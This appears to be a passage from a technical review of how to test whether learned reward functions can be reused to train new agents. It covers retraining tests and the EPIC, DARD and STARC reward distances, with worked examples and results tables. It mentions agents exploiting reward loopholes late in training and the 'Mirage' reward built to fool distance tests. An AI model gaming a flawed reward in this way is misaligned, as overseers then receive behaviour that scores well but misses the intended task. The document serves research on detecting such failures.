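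If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the policy no longer gets stuck on that answer and moves directly to the best one. A policy that already writes the best answer more often than the mediocre one gains little from this error. Errors in the rewards for answers that a policy almost never writes have little effect on it, though they may matter to another policy that writes those answers often.

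Shang and colleagues used these ideas to adjust the accuracy measure for each policy. The adjusted version ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers still score below the policy's current average, because training then generally won't make them more likely. It usually predicted the true gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations were also below 0.4. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

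Which of two reward models trains the better policy can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write their verdicts as text. A policy trained with a 4B judge that had been trained to reason before giving its verdict peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge was at 542. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy trained with the trained judge stayed ahead throughout. In a separate test, the most accurate version of the judge did not produce the best policy.

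Reward models that predict preferences about equally well can also differ greatly in how well they train policies. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compares two such models, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one was much better for reinforcement learning, improving a Llama 3.1 policy by 9.0% on average over 20 benchmarks.

### Rewards learned from expert answers

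Some recent work applies IRL to language models, usually to teach reasoning in subjects where no program can check the answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a policy adversarially on experts' answers, much as GAIL does. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) is also adversarial and needs only the experts' final answers, not their reasoning. The paper notes that several methods keep updating the reward model as the policy improves, but updating it this way doesn't show that the final reward model could train another policy from scratch.

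*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to testing reuse. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to score reasoning steps. A critic trained only to separate the expert's text from the policy's could rely on style, so the positive examples include the policy's own reasoning when it reaches the expert's answer, and the negative examples include expert reasoning with errors added.

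Critics built from Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 chose among 16 answers from a Qwen2.5 model. All 18 combinations of critic, training subject and test subject did better than random choice, by up to 13 points. But this was best-of-N selection, and the Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* also did very well at that yet failed when used in PPO.

R-AIRL's results also show that a reward can help choose between answers and still produce a bad policy when used for training. On school maths problems, a Qwen2.5 policy trained with a reward for every token got 38.4% right, compared with 70.1% for one trained to copy the experts. Yet using the same kind of reward to choose among the weaker policy's answers raised its score by 17.4 points.

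## Testing whether a learned reward can be reused

A reward that gives good answers in a list the highest scores can still train a bad policy, so the most direct way to test a reward for reuse is to train new agents on it. McKinney and colleagues call for more such tests, noting that the few earlier papers to run them usually gave them only a short section.

### The retraining test

Combining the practice of several studies gives this procedure:

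1. Run the reward learning several times from scratch and freeze each finished reward, because the same method can produce a good reward on one run and a bad one on the next.
2. Train several new agents on each frozen reward, starting from different random weights. Keep the algorithm and environment the same as before.
3. Train other new agents on the true reward with the same settings, as a baseline.
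4. Change one thing at a time: the learning algorithm, the length of training, the dynamics and then the body. Retune the settings and train a new baseline after each change.
5. Use only the learned reward to decide which saved version of each agent to keep, then score that version on the true task.

If a test changes two things at once, it is unclear which one caused a failure. The easiest change is to train for longer, which can expose loopholes that agents find only late in training, as happened with the repaired insulin reward of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

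*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a model for testing a reward with different learning algorithms. It compared handwritten rewards by training agents with three algorithms (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA), six learning rates, three rates of random exploration and ten seeds, for a total of 540 training runs per reward. It measured the final return and the area under the learning curve, which is larger when agents learn quickly, and averaged the results over all the agents. That suited its purpose, but a test of reuse should report each algorithm separately, because a reward that fails completely with one algorithm could still have a decent average.

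Step 5 matters because someone who reuses a reward usually has no true score for deciding when to stop training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. Of the 30 design choices it tested, only four clearly helped. One was keeping the policy version with the highest return under its own reward. If the reward has a loophole, this rule may select the version that exploits it most, and the test needs to reveal that exploitation.

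### Telling a wrong reward from failed training

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a correct reward fails a retraining test if the algorithm can't optimise it, and a wrong reward passes if its errors don't matter in the test environment.

The baseline in step 3 shows whether the algorithm can learn the task, but not whether the learned reward is wrong or only hard to learn from. As with a new body, scoring good and bad behaviour with the learned reward helps distinguish these cases. The tester can run a policy known to be good, such as the baseline agent, from the same starting states as the new agent and compare their returns under the *learned* reward.

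Suppose the good policy merges safely onto the motorway and has a learned return of 50, while the new agent merges badly. If the new agent's learned return is 70, the reward is wrong, because it gives this bad merging a higher return than good merging. If the new agent's learned return is 30, the training failed, because it didn't find the better behaviour that the learned reward already scores higher. The reward could still be wrong in this second case, since a stronger algorithm might learn to merge well or might find a bad way of merging that earns 70.

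A high score under the true reward is also limited evidence that a learned reward can be reused. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A new agent trained on this reward goes to A. If the environment changes so that A is unreachable, an agent following the same reward goes to C, the user's last choice. Retraining in the original environment would not reveal this error, even with many random seeds.

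### EPIC: comparing rewards without training

When the true reward is available, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly. Comparing the raw numbers doesn't work, because shaping and rescaling change them without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues therefore designed a distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that ignores both. It first converts each reward to a canonical form:

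C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from distributions the researcher chooses. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, it lowers the reward for leaving s by 1. It also lowers the average that the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. A change in the potential of s′ cancels in the same way. The last term removes what is left over, including any constant added to every reward.

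This example uses two states, one action and γ = 0.5, and weights every state equally in the averages. R is 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2 and 0 otherwise. R′ is 2R plus shaping with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 2.

| Move | R | R′ | C(R) | C(R′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.75 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 → 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

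For the move from 1 to 2, R averages 0.5 over the moves out of state 1, 0 over the moves out of state 2 and 0.25 overall. So C(R) is 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, the coverage distribution, and turns it into the Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. In the example, the raw rewards have a correlation of about 0.93, which would give a distance of 0.19 even though both describe the same task. After the conversion, R′ is exactly twice R, and because correlation ignores scale, the EPIC distance is 0.

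Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most this much true return, compared with the best possible agent:

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two optimal agents' transitions. If either agent makes some transition ten times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution, K is at least 10. The bound holds under any dynamics, provided K is large enough to cover the transitions made there, so it can apply to untested environments.

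The bound is loose, though. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and true rewards that are all +1 or −1, an EPIC distance of 0.1 allows a loss of 160, and the largest possible loss is 200. EPIC also gives no lower bound on the loss. If the agent's actions have no effect in the new environment, every policy gets the same return, so the loss is zero however far apart the two rewards are.

### Which transitions to compare

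Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with retraining in the maze from the AIRL experiments, where the wall moves between training and testing. The table gives the distance from the true reward, calculated once on transitions from an agent acting at random and once on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. The last two columns give the true return of new agents, averaged over nine seeds.

| New agent trained on | Distance, random | Distance, mixture | Original maze | Moved wall |
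|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Network fitted to true reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Reward from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The agents trained alongside the two AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, so evaluating only those agents would have hidden the failure. The state-only result conflicts with Fu and colleagues' finding that new agents trained on state-only rewards reached the goal in this maze.

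Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to defeat tests of this kind. It equals the true reward everywhere except at one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random agents rarely reach that spot and experts almost never do, so the distance between the two rewards is tiny on random transitions and almost zero on expert ones. The mixture reaches the spot more often, because the expert gets around the wall and the random actions then take the agent off course. The researchers recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions.

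EPIC can be unreliable for learned rewards because it depends on their values for implausible transitions. Its canonical form draws the current state s and the next state S′ independently, so it needs the reward for going from any state to any other, including a household robot teleporting across a room. Gleave and colleagues intended this, since a transition that is impossible now might become possible under new dynamics. But a learned network has never trained on such transitions, so its outputs for them are close to arbitrary.

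In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) tested a reward that matched a shaped version of the true one on every possible transition but returned random noise on impossible ones. The agent's task was to steer between bouncing balls to a goal. New agents trained on the noisy reward did as well as those trained on the shaped one, yet the noisy reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, almost as high as for an unrelated reward.

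If researchers have only recorded rewards and can't query the reward function, their data won't include the impossible transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has 10,000 ordered pairs of states, though an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. They also used 1,000 random shapings to estimate a canonical reward whose correct value was 0. The standard deviation of EPIC's estimate was 0 with all the transitions, 2.84 with a third of them missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their alternative distance, SRRD, uses averages that depend less on the missing transitions, and they prove an upper bound on the loss for it. Their application sorts agents by the rewards inferred from their behaviour, which doesn't test whether those rewards could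 train new agents.

### DARD and STARC

Wulfe and colleagues' own remedy is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It keeps EPIC's second step but uses a model of the environment to choose the states in the first:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Now S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The method was tested on a simulated arm reaching for a target, among other tasks. The distances below were computed from transitions generated by random actions.

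| New agent trained on | EPIC | DARD | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.4 |
| Network fitted to shaped reward values | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Reward from comparisons | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

DARD, unlike EPIC, ranks the two learned rewards in the right order. But its distances for them are nearly equal, even though one reward trained excellent agents and the other trained poor ones. In this case, the size of the gap between the distances did not indicate how much the agents' performance would differ.

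Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD is also sensitive to noise when all the nearby transitions have similar rewards, which is common for robots that act in very short time steps. They give no bound on the loss. The last term in DARD can still involve impossible transitions, since S″ follows s′, not S′. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC* that DARD can therefore give a positive distance between two rewards that differ only on transitions that can't happen.

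They propose a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). One version starts with the canonical form

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′) − V^π(s)]

where π is any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and S′ is the state that actually follows. This is the advantage of action a under π. It removes redistribution between next states as well as shaping. The method then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment.

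STARC also bounds the loss from both sides. Suppose training replaces one policy with another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The resulting loss of true return is at most

U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. There is also always some such replacement whose loss is at least a smaller constant, L, times the same product. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that some replacement really would do harm. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives neither guarantee when one measures the loss against the range of possible returns. EPIC's bound uses the size of the reward instead, and large shaping terms can make a reward huge even though the best and worst policies earn almost the same.

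In the three-state example's original environment, the recorded reward has a STARC distance of 0 from the true one, since both rank all policies identically. After the two actions swap destinations, the rankings are exactly opposite and the distance rises to 2, the maximum when both steps use Euclidean length. EPIC with uniform weights gives about 0.76 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the dynamics. A tester using EPIC would therefore have detected a difference between the rewards before knowing about the swap, while STARC shows whether that difference matters in a particular environment. Anyone using STARC to test reuse has to calculate it with the new environment's dynamics, as Skalse and colleagues advise.

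They compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the loss suffered by optimal policies was 0.856 for this version of STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. In larger problems, the distances have to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. On a simulated arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward, so the estimates were inaccurate but in the right order. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating V^π in a large environment can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid.

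### Distance and ease of learning

All these distances ignore shaping by design, but shaping can greatly affect how well an agent learns. In the bouncing-balls task, the shaped reward is at distance 0 from the true one, but new agents scored 12.0 with the shaped reward and 9.6 with the true one. A reward learned from comparisons had a DARD distance of 0.11, and agents trained on it still scored 10.8.

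*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) explicitly aims to produce aligned rewards "rather than reward functions that can train policies". It scores a learned reward by how closely the reward's ranking of trajectories matches the true reward's, partly because training policies in the paper's environments takes so many resources. The aim is reasonable for someone who wants to know which behaviour a reward scores highly, but anyone planning to reuse the reward also needs it to train policies.

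Gleave et al. and Wulfe et al. compared distances with retraining for only a handful of rewards in each environment, some nearly perfect and others badly wrong. A distance can help reject the badly wrong ones, but someone choosing a reward to reuse may have several plausible candidates.

Such candidates can differ greatly in how well they train a policy. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing task, and the policies trained on them had success rates from 0% to 89%. The experiments with EPIC and DARD don't test whether a distance between rewards could have been used to pick the best of the eight.

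### When there is no true reward

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for datasets that contain true rewards. Outside benchmarks, true rewards are usually unavailable, so people learn a reward instead.

One way to test a learned reward is to train new agents on it and have people judge their behaviour. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, two of the researchers rated videos of trained policies. Their ratings of whether the task was complete had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient and 0.26 on tasks with a simulated humanoid. Some failures are hard to see on video. For example, one robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

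People should watch the agents even when a trusted score exists. On the humanoid's walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote a policy that hopped backwards and another that rocked on the spot, and these earned about as much. A learned reward that perfectly reproduced this reference reward would pass the retraining test but still describe the wrong task.

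Gleave and colleagues suggest using distances between rewards even without full access to the true reward. Researchers can learn rewards from different data or with different methods, measure the distances between them and look for clusters. A reward in a large cluster is more likely to be right because several methods produced similar rewards, although methods that share data or assumptions can also share mistakes.

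The second way suits cases where true labels are expensive but obtainable. Researchers use a large set of labels to carefully learn one stand-in for the true reward, then compare other rewards with it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward 0.10 away from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true one. Researchers still need evidence about the true reward to establish the 0.05 bound.

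### Looking inside the reward network

Researchers can also examine how a reward network calculates its output. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* used saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output, and tested interpretations of those maps with artificial inputs.

One network learned its reward in a grid where an agent walks to a goal block in one of two corners. Its input was a pair of pictures showing the grid before and after each move. The true reward is 1 if the agent in the second picture covers a goal block that was visible in the first, and 0 otherwise. The saliency maps showed that the network mostly ignored the first picture. The researchers guessed that it gave 0 whenever a goal block was visible in the second picture and 1 otherwise. That rule works in this grid because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

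They tested the guess with scenes that never occur in the grid. When they deleted the goal block, the network output a value close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. It output a value close to 0 when they added a second goal block and placed the agent on one of the two, although the agent had then reached a goal.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network's output depended most consistently on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a reward. When the researchers hid the score from the trained network, its output became much noisier. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball instead. The researchers recommend hiding the score in tests of reward learning.

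Neither discovery meant that retraining would fail. New agents trained on the first network's reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goal blocks, where many of the network's outputs were wrong. Agents trained on the noisy Seaquest reward also performed somewhat similarly to agents trained on the true one. The paper concludes that these techniques can show when a reward's output will change, but not whether the change will affect the policy.

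A clean saliency map does not prove that a learned reward is safe either, since it covers only the inputs that someone thought to examine. Maps made from an expert's path through the maze would miss Mirage's only error, which is in a place the expert almost never visits.
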